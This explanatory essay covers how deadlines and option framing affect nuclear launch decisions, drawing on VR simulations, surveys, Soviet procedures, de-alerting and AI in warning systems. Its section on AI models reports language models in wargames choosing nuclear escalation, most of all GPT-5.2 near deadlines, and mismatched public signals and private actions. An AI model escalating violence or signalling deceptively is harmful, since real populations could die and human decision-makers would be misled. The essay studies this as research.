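Nobody can test how a real president would respond to an unresolved alarm, but researchers have put students, policy professionals, survey respondents and AI models in a similar position. A deadline can affect their choices by leaving less time to think and by making the present moment the last chance to act. Few of the experiments separate these effects.

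### A virtual president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the president's card of launch codes. Before collecting any data, Weiner (2020) explained the simulation's purpose in *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*. Deterrence theory assumes leaders can weigh the consequences of their actions, but research on decisions under stress suggests that they often fall back on emotion, past experience and rules of thumb.

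According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the two researchers collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations.

Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, described the simulation for the Guardian after trying it himself. The participant sits in the Oval Office while a television report covers Russian troop movements, until a siren sounds and an officer leads the way to an underground situation room. A voice reports that Russia has launched 299 missiles and that an estimated two million Americans will die. Officers believe with high confidence that the missiles are heading for the United States, most likely for the ICBM silos. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer is talking about evacuation by helicopter, and the national security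 adviser is stuck in traffic.

A digital clock counts down from 15 minutes. It showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds when a general appeared on Borger's screen and told him that if he did not decide before it reached zero, "we will lose our entire ICBM force". A military aide then laid out three options:

- a limited strike on Russia's silos and main submarine and bomber bases, killing 5 to 15 million people
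- a full-scale strike on Russia's nuclear forces, killing 10 to 25 million
- a strike that also hits war industries and the Russian leadership, killing 30 to 45 million

None of the three options was to wait. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) reported that when a participant hesitates, the voice from Strategic Command becomes insistent: "Mr. President, I need your guidance!"

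Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. According to press reports, 90% of the 79 participants did. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, gives the share as two-thirds. If both figures describe the same people, they differ by about 18 participants. The gap may arise because the higher figure includes people who ordered a strike for after the first impact, which is a decision to ride out the attack rather than launch on warning. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in a public archive, with release set for December 2025, so that other researchers can count the choices themselves.

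In the interviews, participants told Weiner they wished they knew more or that something had been unclear, but that they felt pressure to decide anyway. She thought some had picked an option "just because they want to be over". She told Riles that people in a crisis revert to language they have learned, and talk about protecting military assets rather than human survival. Many participants launched even after warnings that the alarm might be false.

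Borger chose none of the three options. He asked whether the alarm could be a cyber attack, and his aides said they could not be sure. He then ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons, to go ahead only after missiles had landed, and was advised to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he was dead by then. He had to devise this plan under time pressure, and an aide asked how he would face the country if he failed to respond.

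### How much the simulation can show

The launch rate alone does not show that the participants reasoned poorly, although Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security said the results called into question whether a president would decide rationally. The participants heard a high-confidence warning during a crisis, and a general told them that waiting would lose the whole ICBM force. Someone who believed both could calculate a launch threshold and find that the evidence exceeded it. Better evidence of poor reasoning is that some participants chose an option in order to end the session, and some chose a larger strike than protecting the missiles required.

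The general's statement also makes waiting look worse than it probably would be. By Montoya and Kemp's figures, about 100 silo missiles would survive, in addition to the submarines at sea. Participants might choose differently if they heard that "you will lose most of the silo missiles, but several hundred warheads at sea will be safe." A real general might well use the alarming version, so the simulation may be realistic, but it measures the effect of the briefing along with that of the deadline.

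The simulation has no real stakes, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants know that nobody will die, so launching is easier for them than for a president. They may also feel that waiting is a failure to take part, because the researchers built the simulation around nuclear war. But they do not fear for their own lives or their families', and that fear might make a real president more likely to launch.

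Few participants had any experience of the real procedure, but Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills. A policy professional who has never seen the options may therefore be a fair substitute for most presidents. The bigger difference is that a president should have advisers on the line who have spent their careers judging warnings.

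The project also had a campaigning side. Weiner and Kütt designed the simulation in cooperation with Global Zero, which helped to pay for it. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* presented it as a credible, first-hand experience of the American procedure, and Weiner hoped that members of Congress who tried it would see the consequences of their choices on nuclear policy. This does not make the data wrong, but it gave the designers reasons to make the scenario frightening, and a frightening scenario is a poor test of how people behave when an alarm is doubtful.

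### When "don't launch" is on the list

Weiner and others then ran a survey experiment to test the effect of one feature of the simulation, its lack of a card for doing nothing. Some respondents saw only strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was on the list, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. The increase came largely from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that these people had wanted not to launch all along, but under pressure had not thought of rejecting the whole list.

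Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, describe the effect as large, with many people choosing "no launch" when they can see that option and most retaliating when they cannot. Neither account gives percentages, and early in 2026 the full paper, by Weiner, Slovic, Post and others, was still a manuscript. The direction of the result is plausible, but outsiders still don't know how large the effect is.

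A "don't launch" card is also ambiguous. It could mean never retaliating, or waiting for the impact and then deciding, as Borger did. A president might reject the first but accept the second. A more informative experiment on launch on warning would offer "wait for a detonation, then choose" as a separate option, with the forces that would survive printed next to it.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question, how adding another strike option affects people's choices. In the autumn of 2024, 2,957 American adults read a mock news story about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. They chose between continuing the war, in which American soldiers would die, and ending it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Half read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half read that it would kill two million.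 Later, everyone learned that the military had two possible targets, one with each death toll, and chose again.

| | First saw the 100,000-death strike | First saw the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the strike when only one was on offer | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Chose either strike when both were on offer | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| Chose the larger strike when both were on offer | 4.0% | 5.1% |

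In the right-hand column, adding a smaller strike raised support for nuclear use by more than 12 percentage points. The increase came from 169 people, nearly a fifth of those who had first preferred the ground war, who now accepted a nuclear strike because it killed fewer people than the larger one. One wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain". Both groups ended with the same three options and differed only in what they had seen first, yet 40% of one group and 32% of the other chose a nuclear strike.

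Post, who used to advise on nuclear strikes at Strategic Command, described this to Scientific American as a decoy effect, in which adding a worse option makes another look better, as an overpriced medium popcorn does for a large one. The detailed results do not support that name. Adding the worse strike in the left-hand column changed total support by less than one point, whereas support rose when planners added a milder strike. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues therefore call it comparative evaluation, meaning that people judge an option against the other options offered instead of on its own merits.

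The finding matters for American planning because the Trump administration's review reportedly gives more weight to limited strikes. A president whose war plans include several small strikes may find the smallest option easier to accept than if the plans included only large ones. But the survey tested nuclear first use in a war that America was winning, with a non-nuclear option always available and no time limit. Someone who thinks missiles are on their way has a different reason to strike, so the comparison with a worse option may matter more or less.

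Weiner wants advisers to present the option not to launch with the same visual and audio support as the strikes. Slovic and colleagues would add "pause and verify" to the page that lists the strikes. Either change would cost almost nothing and use none of the president's time. A president might still not choose the option if officers describe it in one grudging sentence, since in the virtual situation room the pressure came from the people as much as from the cards.

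How the choice is presented can also reduce support for nuclear use. Sagan and Valentino, who created the Iran scenario, found in 2025 that support fell when people considered that American nuclear use might encourage others to do the same to America or its allies. The effect persisted despite counterarguments, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, Stanford's international security research centre. A one-minute briefing is unlikely to include such an argument.

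### Anger, punishment and soldiers' lives

In the same survey, support for a nuclear strike varied widely with respondents' punitive attitudes. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues scored these attitudes using eight questions on subjects such as the death penalty, abortion and whether some people deserve to suffer. People who gave five or more punitive answers were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who gave one or none. More than 40% of the most punitive group would have killed 100,000 or even two million civilians to save 100 American soldiers.

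Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (43.5% to 20.6%), mostly because they scored higher on punitiveness. Among highly punitive people, support was almost identical in the two parties, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

Women supported nuclear strikes more often than men whenever the story said how many American soldiers would die in the ground war, but less often when it mentioned only political tension and public opposition at home. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues infer that the women in the sample cared more about protecting the troops. Among all respondents, support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the story mentioned no deaths to 50% when 40,000 soldiers were at risk.

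Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025), in *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons*, studied how people explained such choices. The kind of thinking participants described varied with the option they had just picked, and with their gender, party and punitive attitudes. Some of the reasoning may therefore have come after the choice, so interviews after a simulation also call for caution.

Emotions may matter more than party or gender when time is short. Post, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, asked people how they would feel if they were the target of a serious military escalation. In a military sample, 89% expected to feel high levels of anger and 29% high levels of fear. Earlier research found that fear makes people overestimate and avoid risks, whereas anger makes them underestimate and accept them. An angry leader might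 therefore give too little weight to the possibility that an alarm is false.

The officers made these predictions about their own feelings while calm, and they might be terrified two minutes after a siren. Fear would not necessarily lead to restraint, because a frightened leader may see waiting as the risky choice.

If presidents vary as much as these respondents do, the chance of a launch on a false alarm changes with each new president. The 50% average that Barrett and colleagues assumed for a crisis would then combine leaders who would almost never launch with leaders who almost always would, and a country cannot know in advance which kind it has elected.

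### AI models with a last turn

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategist at King's College London, had three large language models lead rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models played six games in different scenarios, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

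On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither could see the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models read verbal descriptions of the actions. For the analysis, Payne used a scale hidden from the models, on which 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic strikes and 1,000 all-out war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

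Nine games had no stated deadline but stopped after 40 turns at most. The scenario specified a time limit in the other twelve. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Games won | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one because it became willing to escalate. Without a deadline, its highest action in a typical game was 175, a form of nuclear posturing, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. With a deadline, the typical maximum was 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one game about the survival of a regime, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, near the end, just after Gemini had predicted a conventional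 mobilisation. The accident rule turned the campaign into all-out war.

The scenario closest to launch on warning is one in which each side fears a first strike. In one game of this scenario, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, the only time any model did so in the tournament. In another, GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning" on the fifth turn, and an accident again turned it into all-out war. Both games ended much sooner than the average deadline game, which lasted 11 turns. Schelling's theory of reciprocal fear would predict something like this, but two games that ended in all-out war for different reasons are very little evidence for it.

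All of these results come from a small number of games. If deadlines made no difference, and GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have been in deadline games about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but it is the most dramatic of the three models' results, and singling it out overstates the evidence. Payne acknowledges the more basic problem that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones. A scenario about the survival of a regime might provoke escalation with or without a time limit.

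The deadline also works differently from a president's. A model has as much time to think on turn 19 as on turn 3, but a losing side near the deadline has no later chance to recover, so a gamble on a nuclear strike looks better than certain defeat. This pressure is like the fear that silo missiles will be useless after an incoming strike lands, but without the need to decide quickly. In the game about the regime, GPT-5.2 wrote that existential framing and time pressure might bias its judgement "toward worst-case interpretations", and it escalated anyway. No player in the games has to judge a sensor report, so the games provide no information about false alarms.

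No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of choices. Listing a peaceful option changed many people's answers in Weiner's survey but did not lead these models to concede, which is a reason not to treat them as stand-ins for human leaders. In another wargame, about a US–China conflict, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

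The results matter more directly if officials use such models to prepare options, which is separate from letting the models control weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* when explaining why they tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios written by experts. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

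Their design varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. For three models, the added sentences led to more nuclear choices. The design had no deadline condition, so it does not test whether Payne's result holds. But all five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases, which is a reason to doubt results from single games. Payne's pairs of models met about once in each scenario, and a second game might have ended differently.

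Restraint was also much more common in the benchmark than in the tournament. A newer version of Gemini chose no escalation in 58% of answers, more than any other model, although it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. The two results are compatible, because a model answering a single question with five options does not carry a reputation or a losing position from one turn to the next. But they show that a model's behaviour in one format is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

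### Changing the length of the window

The virtual-reality study gave everyone the same kind of time limit, the surveys had no time limit, and Payne's time limits varied along with the scenario. The simplest way to measure the effect of a deadline would be to randomly assign people to different time limits, such as five, 15 or 30 minutes, in the same scenario. That would take more participants than The Nuclear Biscuit had. If 90% of people launched under the short limit and 70% under a longer one, researchers would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

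Such an experiment could also separate the effect of thinking time from the effect of new evidence. In one version, participants would get extra minutes but no new information. A leader with a fixed launch threshold should then make the same choice as before, so any change would come from having time to calm down, ask questions or think of an option not on the list. In another version, a radar report confirming or contradicting the attack would arrive during the extra minutes. If participants waited for the report but ignored it, a longer window would be worth much less than the calculations of the value of waiting imply.

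An experiment on how well people judge a warning would have to include false alarms. If every session begins with a high-confidence report of 299 missiles, the results can't distinguish a participant who judges evidence well from one who launches on any warning. Half the sessions could instead contain a false alarm, with clues like those that officers used to dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1980. A group that launched in 90% of real attacks and 85% of false alarms would barely be using the evidence, while a group that launched in 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms would be using it well.

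Participants who went through many sessions might learn to expect false alarms and become more sceptical than a president who faces one warning in a career. Researchers could avoid this by giving each person a single session, but they would need a larger sample. Psychologists are only beginning to review what they know in this area. Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's school of public affairs, announced that a team there had published the first review in almost four decades of the research on how people respond to nuclear weapons.

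## Arrangements that give a leader more time

Governments and their advisers have proposed many ways to relieve the time pressure on a leader, though nobody has measured how much having more time would improve the decision. Some proposals would give the leader more minutes to decide. Others would help the leader use the same minutes better, or would let the leader decide after the warheads were due to land.

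| What changes | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| The need to decide within the window | Waiting for nuclear explosions, delayed orders, missiles that take hours to prepare, forces and command links that survive an attack |
| The length of the window | Better sensors, advance notice of launches, submarines farther from the opponent's coast |
| The use of the window | Rehearsals, prepared procedures, clearer displays, AI that checks alarms |

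The arrangements in the top row offer the most time, since removing the need to decide can turn minutes into hours. They also face the most opposition, because several of them weaken the threat to launch before impact.

### Enabling a launch without ordering it

The Soviet Union separated the decision to enable a launch from the decision to launch. In the second half of the 1960s, the government appointed a commission to settle a dispute between rival missile designers who were promoting different nuclear strategies. The commission recommended riding out an attack in hardened silos, and the government rejected launch on warning. Podvig's reasons for this include the short warning time and the fact that American missiles were then too inaccurate for a disarming strike. The command system's engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large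 asteroid.

In Podvig's reconstruction, the procedure had six steps.

1. In peacetime, the command network could not transmit a launch order. The General Staff could probably raise the forces' readiness in a crisis, but only the national leadership could unlock the network.
2. The warning system raised an alarm and graded it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at the early-warning army's command centre may have had to confirm it first, though the gravest alarms perhaps went straight to the General Staff.
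3. The General Staff's duty officer connected the leaders over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary (today the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
4. If they agreed, they unlocked the network by sending the preliminary command from their portable terminals.
5. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, which it expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
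6. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against it. They might have left a single missile, or even a single explosion, unanswered as a probable accident.

The leaders therefore made their hurried choice at step 4, where a mistake would not launch any weapons. They could reasonably act on weak evidence at that step, as American officers did when they started bomber engines in June 1980. By step 6 a false alarm would have been obvious, because nothing would have exploded.

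The main objection to waiting is that the leaders may be dead, or cut off from their forces, by the time explosions confirm the attack. Soviet engineers dealt with this by building backup command posts and a communication system called Perimeter, which used special missiles that could send a launch order to individual silos, bypassing every command post in between. As in the 1983 procedure, a reserve command post could give the order only after a preliminary command, confirmed explosions and the loss of higher command.

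The documents show that this system never operated automatically, although many accounts call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it that way. Someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation, though outsiders do not know how much freedom the reserve crew had. Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, in which the reserve post would have ordered a launch as soon as all the conditions held, perhaps with no human involved. The government would have activated this mode during a "threatening period" and told its adversary, to discourage an attack on the leadership, but the documents show that the idea had too little support among the leaders.

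A country that waits for explosions before launching loses many of its silo missiles. The Soviet Union could accept this loss because its plans required retaliation against fairly few targets. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. From the early 1980s, the country also hardened its forces so that missiles could launch after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. This would have saved missiles only if the warheads arrived over a long enough period, because few missiles would be left to launch if all the warheads landed within a few minutes.

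The procedure reduced the danger of a Soviet mistake, but it could not reassure American officials because Moscow never told them about it. An explanation might not have convinced them, since they saw the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability and doubted Moscow's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

### An order that the president can cancel

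Winnefeld proposes letting an American president order a strike that begins a few hours later, an option he calls "decide under attack". Submarines, bombers that had taken off at once and any surviving ICBMs would carry out the strike. The president would cancel the order if the alarm proved false, but the strike would go ahead if a real attack killed the president.

| Situation | If the only choices are to launch now or do nothing | With a delayed order |
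|---|---|---|
| The attack is real and the president is certain | The president launches at once | The president can still launch at once, or can delay and adjust the strike after seeing the damage |
| The attack is real but the president is in doubt and does not launch | An attack that kills the president may prevent retaliation | Retaliation follows within hours, even if the president is dead |
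| The alarm is false and the president launches | A nuclear war begins by mistake | The president cancels the strike when nothing explodes |
| The alarm is false and the president does not launch | A close call | A close call, as long as any order is successfully cancelled |

Winnefeld expects the option to improve the outcome in all four situations. It clearly does in the two middle rows, the situations he most wants to prevent. In the last row it could make matters worse, because a president who would otherwise have done nothing might issue a delayed order that someone would then have to cancel.

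He concedes one way the plan could fail. The president orders a delayed strike on a false warning, and then either the whole command system fails in peacetime or the president is incapacitated with no successor at hand. After watching many exercises, he considers this far less likely than a wrong choice by a president unsure whether the attack is real.

The evidence needed for a delayed order depends on how likely the cancellation is to fail. In an earlier illustration, a mistaken launch did 1,000 units of harm, and waiting brought a 20% chance of a command collapse that would cost 500. A delayed order protects against that collapse, which is worth about 100 if the attack is real. If one cancellation in 1,000 fails, a delayed order on a false alarm does 1 unit of expected harm, and the threshold for giving it is

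1 / (1 + 100) = 1%

The threshold for an immediate launch in the same illustration was 91%. With these numbers, a president could give a delayed order on evidence too weak to justify an immediate launch.

But the event that causes the false alarm might also keep the cancellation from getting through. A saboteur who faked an attack would try to block the president's next message, and an ordinary breakdown can both cut communications and cause an alarm, as the relay station fire of 1961 showed. If the cancellation failed one time in ten, the threshold would rise to 50%. Winnefeld considers only the loss of the entire command system, but a single submarine that missed the cancellation could start the war, and submarines are among the hardest forces to reach.

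Any delayed order therefore needs a rule for crews who hear nothing. If the rule is to fire, a radio failure can turn a false alarm into a war, but if it is to hold, an attacker can prevent retaliation by cutting communications. The Soviet condition would reduce the danger of a mistake, because nobody would carry out the order without confirmed nuclear explosions. A submerged crew could not easily confirm them, so an airborne command post or other survivable headquarters would have to.

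Bombers already give the president a strike that can be recalled, but Winnefeld argues that they are a small part of the force, rarely stand on alert, and might not survive or stay in contact. He would also keep the ICBMs, partly as insurance against a technical failure in other weapons and partly so that a president who was certain could launch immediately. Keeping them preserves the old deadline for launching before they are destroyed, so an adviser could still warn the president that they were about to be lost. That warning would be easier to resist if the president could order retaliation without firing at once.

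### Taking missiles off high alert

De-alerting takes missiles off high alert through a physical change, such as storing the warheads separately, that prevents a launch for hours, days or longer. By the time anyone could fire, an attack would have landed or a false alarm would have become clear. By contrast, late in the Cold War, about 90% of the Minuteman force could reportedly launch within three minutes of a valid order.

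Ford traces the case for this change to Bruce Blair and Scott Sagan. Blair argued that if a country's command system cannot survive an attack, its leaders will feel driven in an emergency to launch on warning whatever their official policy, so the safest course is to make such a launch impossible. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in his theory of "normal accidents" that accidents are inevitable in organisations whose parts interact in complicated ways and whose operations leave little slack. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity and can hide faults. Sagan thought that better sensors, computers and a force able to launch on warning had made the American system more prone to such accidents.

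De-alerting reduces the risk of accidents (Ford's Type B risk), but its critics fear that it increases the risk of deliberate use in a crisis (Type A). They argue that Blair and Sagan consider only the minutes after an alarm and overlook the days in which a government can manage a crisis without appearing to prepare for war. A country with no missiles ready has to start preparing them early, and its opponent then has a reason to do the same.

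Suppose one country needs six hours to restore its missiles to alert and the other needs 24. If both start at the same time, the faster country has 18 hours in which its missiles are ready and its opponent's are not. It knows the advantage will disappear, which gives it a reason to attack at once. A government that keeps some missiles ready does not face this pressure, and can wait to raise its alert level until it wants to send a signal, as the United States did during the Middle East war of October 1973.

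Verification does not solve the problem. If each country can watch the other's missiles, each will see the other's first step back towards alert and hurry to match it. If neither can watch, each will suspect the other of hiding some missiles on alert and may hide some of its own. In the worst case Ford describes, both countries have hidden missiles on alert and each believes the other has none. One might then attack because it thinks the other is defenceless, and the other would retaliate with its hidden missiles.

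American and Russian forces would also have to return to alert at the same rate, which is difficult because the forces are different. Some measures would require American submarines to come back to port to load warheads, while Russia depends more on land-based missiles. Ford cites a Russian view that achieving both equal times and effective monitoring is "an almost insoluble task".

Supporters of de-alerting point out that Washington and Moscow took thousands of warheads off alert in 1991. Ford answers that most of those weapons were surplus and due to be eliminated, and that both countries kept other missiles ready, so the episode is weak evidence about taking every weapon off alert. Blair himself conceded that countries in a crisis would be prone to "breakneck re-alerting". He suggested that keeping some forces ready, along with inactive weapons that an opponent could not destroy, would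 make a crisis more stable.

Blair's answer is convincing for the United States as long as its submarines stay at sea. If it took only its ICBMs off alert, an opponent that won the race could destroy most of them but would gain little, because eight submarines would still carry about 720 warheads. The critics' argument is much stronger against taking all weapons off alert, or when applied to a country that depends on land-based missiles.

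Chambers and colleagues, in their study for the Pentagon, also objected that crews with no daily alert duty would lose proficiency and might make mistakes when preparing the missiles during a crisis. As a more modest safeguard, American missiles are already normally aimed at the open ocean, so one launched by accident would land in the sea. This does not help with a launch on a false alarm, because crews would change the targets before firing, which they can do quickly.

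Podvig's suggestion of lowering alert levels in secret avoids a visible race but gives the other country no reassurance. Chambers and colleagues warned that an adversary would probably learn of any secret change to American procedure. If it did, the government would lose the deterrent effect that secrecy was meant to preserve.

### Better warning

Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep prompt launch for its deterrent value, and also because they judged that fears of a mistaken war were valid but often overstated. They noted that Russia and China kept most of their mobile missiles in garrison and most of their submarines in port, and took this as evidence that neither was especially worried about an American first strike. This was a reasonable inference about peacetime in 2019, but it is weaker for a crisis, and China has since put part of its missile force on continuous alert.

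Chambers and colleagues proposed reducing the pressure to launch on warning while keeping the option to do so. They found that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. In Blair's timeline, satellites report a launch after one minute, so faster detection could save at most that minute. They therefore suggested that the United States could give priority to preventing false alarms, by protecting the system against cyber attack and keeping several independent sources of evidence. They made an exception for detecting cruise missiles and glide vehicles aimed at Washington, because a few minutes' extra notice might let the president escape, which would ease the pressure to launch.

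Warning before any launch could add far more time. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routines of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to notice departures from them. Chambers and colleagues wrote that this ability had declined, and wanted to rebuild it so officials could begin consulting while an opponent was still preparing. If the president were already on the line, Blair's window would be five minutes longer.

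The drawback is that analysts might misread an exercise as preparation for war. Chambers and colleagues considered this manageable because early warning would prompt planning, not a launch. That is true if the opponent doesn't notice the planning. If it does, each side's alert may lead the other to raise its own, and officers judging a later alarm may count the same ominous intelligence a second time.

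Advance notice of launches can keep a leader from mistaking a harmless launch for an attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. Such notices work only if they reach the officers who monitor for attacks. In 1995 Norway's notice of a scientific rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators, and the launch set off an alert. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data, but they never opened it.

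Chambers and colleagues also mentioned a long-standing proposal to help Russia improve its own missile warning. This would benefit the United States, because Russian officers who could quickly dismiss a false alarm would be less likely to fire at American cities. Better Russian sensors would probably help more in a crisis than shared American data. An American report that no missiles had left their silos would be weak evidence to a Russian officer, since an attacker would send the same report. Moving submarines away from the opponent's coast would also give the other side more time, and it sharply cut the risk in Barrett and colleagues' model, although it is harder to verify.

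### Better preparation and forces that can wait

The cheapest measures on the Institute for Defense Analyses' list would not add any decision time. Chambers and colleagues proposed a handbook that officials would consult at the start of a conflict with a nuclear-armed opponent. It would describe the opponent's weapons and likely plans, the decisions officials might face and the information each would require. Writing it would force departments to think about these questions in advance and let them fit the procedure to the way a particular president makes decisions.

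Another proposal was for senior advisers to take part in exercises every year. A former elected official or a confidant of the president could play the president in them when the president was unavailable. Military staff had already made the scripts for emergency calls more conversational and had begun training for situations other than a massive attack. A good visual display might help a president understand the situation faster than a voice on the telephone.

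Officials have little time for such exercises, and Chambers and colleagues warned that someone who had attended only one would rely on it too heavily in a real crisis. Participants may also worry that a poor performance will leak. More basically, practice makes a choice faster but not necessarily better. If all the exercises began with a real attack, they would train officials to launch, so some should begin with false alarms.

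Forces that can survive an attack help a leader wait more than rehearsals do, because they reduce what the country loses by waiting and so raise the launch threshold. Mobile ICBMs would be the most direct way to protect the land-based missiles. The Obama administration considered them but chose instead to replace the existing silo missiles. Chambers and colleagues acknowledged the expense and political resistance, but advised designing the new missile so that a mobile version remained possible. The United States could also prepare to send more submarines to sea and disperse its bombers sooner in a crisis, though an opponent might mistake this for preparation to attack.

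The Institute's list included communications that would survive an attack and conventional weapons that could destroy some urgent targets, such as a mobile missile launcher. The conventional weapons would relieve pressure on an American president in a regional war, but might increase it on the country whose launchers were at risk. Chambers and colleagues expected that opponents might respond by building more nuclear weapons.

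### AI in the warning system

Early-warning systems already automate part of missile detection and tracking, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could also combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was working on machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to find connections across satellite, radar and intelligence data that human analysts might miss.

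AI could speed up the assessment, but this would give the president at most three more minutes, because assessment takes only three minutes in Blair's timeline. A president who waited for the radar would gain no time.

Finding errors faster is more valuable. Suppose AI cut the average time to resolve an alarm from three minutes to two, and resolution times still followed the exponential distribution that analysts assume.

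| Time to find the error | Unresolved alarms, three-minute average | Unresolved alarms, two-minute average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 4 minutes | 26% | 14% |

With 16 minutes, the share of unresolved alarms falls by a factor of about 14. The calculation assumes that AI helps as much with the strangest alarms as with ordinary ones, which is doubtful because the alarms that last longest probably least resemble the software's training data. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they must train and test the software on missile tests and simulations. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly reports an attack in fewer than one case in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tests without an error, and the tests would have to resemble the faults that eventually occur.

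Combining all the data in one system could also remove a safeguard. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed alarms because the raw sensor data contradicted the computer's display. If software merged everything into one picture with one confidence score, a fault in the software would affect every screen. Officers would still need to see the separate sensor readings and know which ones the software had ignored.

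A wrong assessment does more harm if people trust it too much. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that advanced models increase automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Suppose the odds of an attack are 10 to 1 based on the sensors, and an officer then confirms the alarm. The odds rise to 990 to 1 if the officer made an independent check as reliable as the second sensor in the earlier illustration, but they stay at 10 to 1 if the officer only repeated what the software reported. A president who hears that officers have "high confidence" cannot tell whether they checked independently.

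*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) argues that the most serious dangers may lie outside the nuclear system. AI can change what commanders believe and speed up decisions in conventional operations, and these shape the information that reaches a president. Agahi gives an example from the 2026 war with Iran, when the American military used AI to identify possible targets and greatly shortened the process. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents it as a warning against relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

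When one side acts faster, it can also leave the other less time to decide. If AI helped a country find its opponent's mobile missiles within minutes, the opponent could no longer be confident that those missiles would survive an attack. It would have more reason to launch on warning, even if neither country gave AI any role in ordering launches.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she credits the safety record so far mostly to conservative engineering, and argues that accidents in complex systems often happen when every part works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded. The software treated this as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines.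 In another case, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front in a planned test. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software selected a better-placed missile, which was live.

AI has improved greatly since 2019, but Leveson's objection is about how engineers could justify trusting it, and better performance on ordinary tasks does not answer that objection. Her examples also resemble the alarm of November 1979, when realistic test data reached a live display. However, the human operators she would rely on also make mistakes, and they have very little time.

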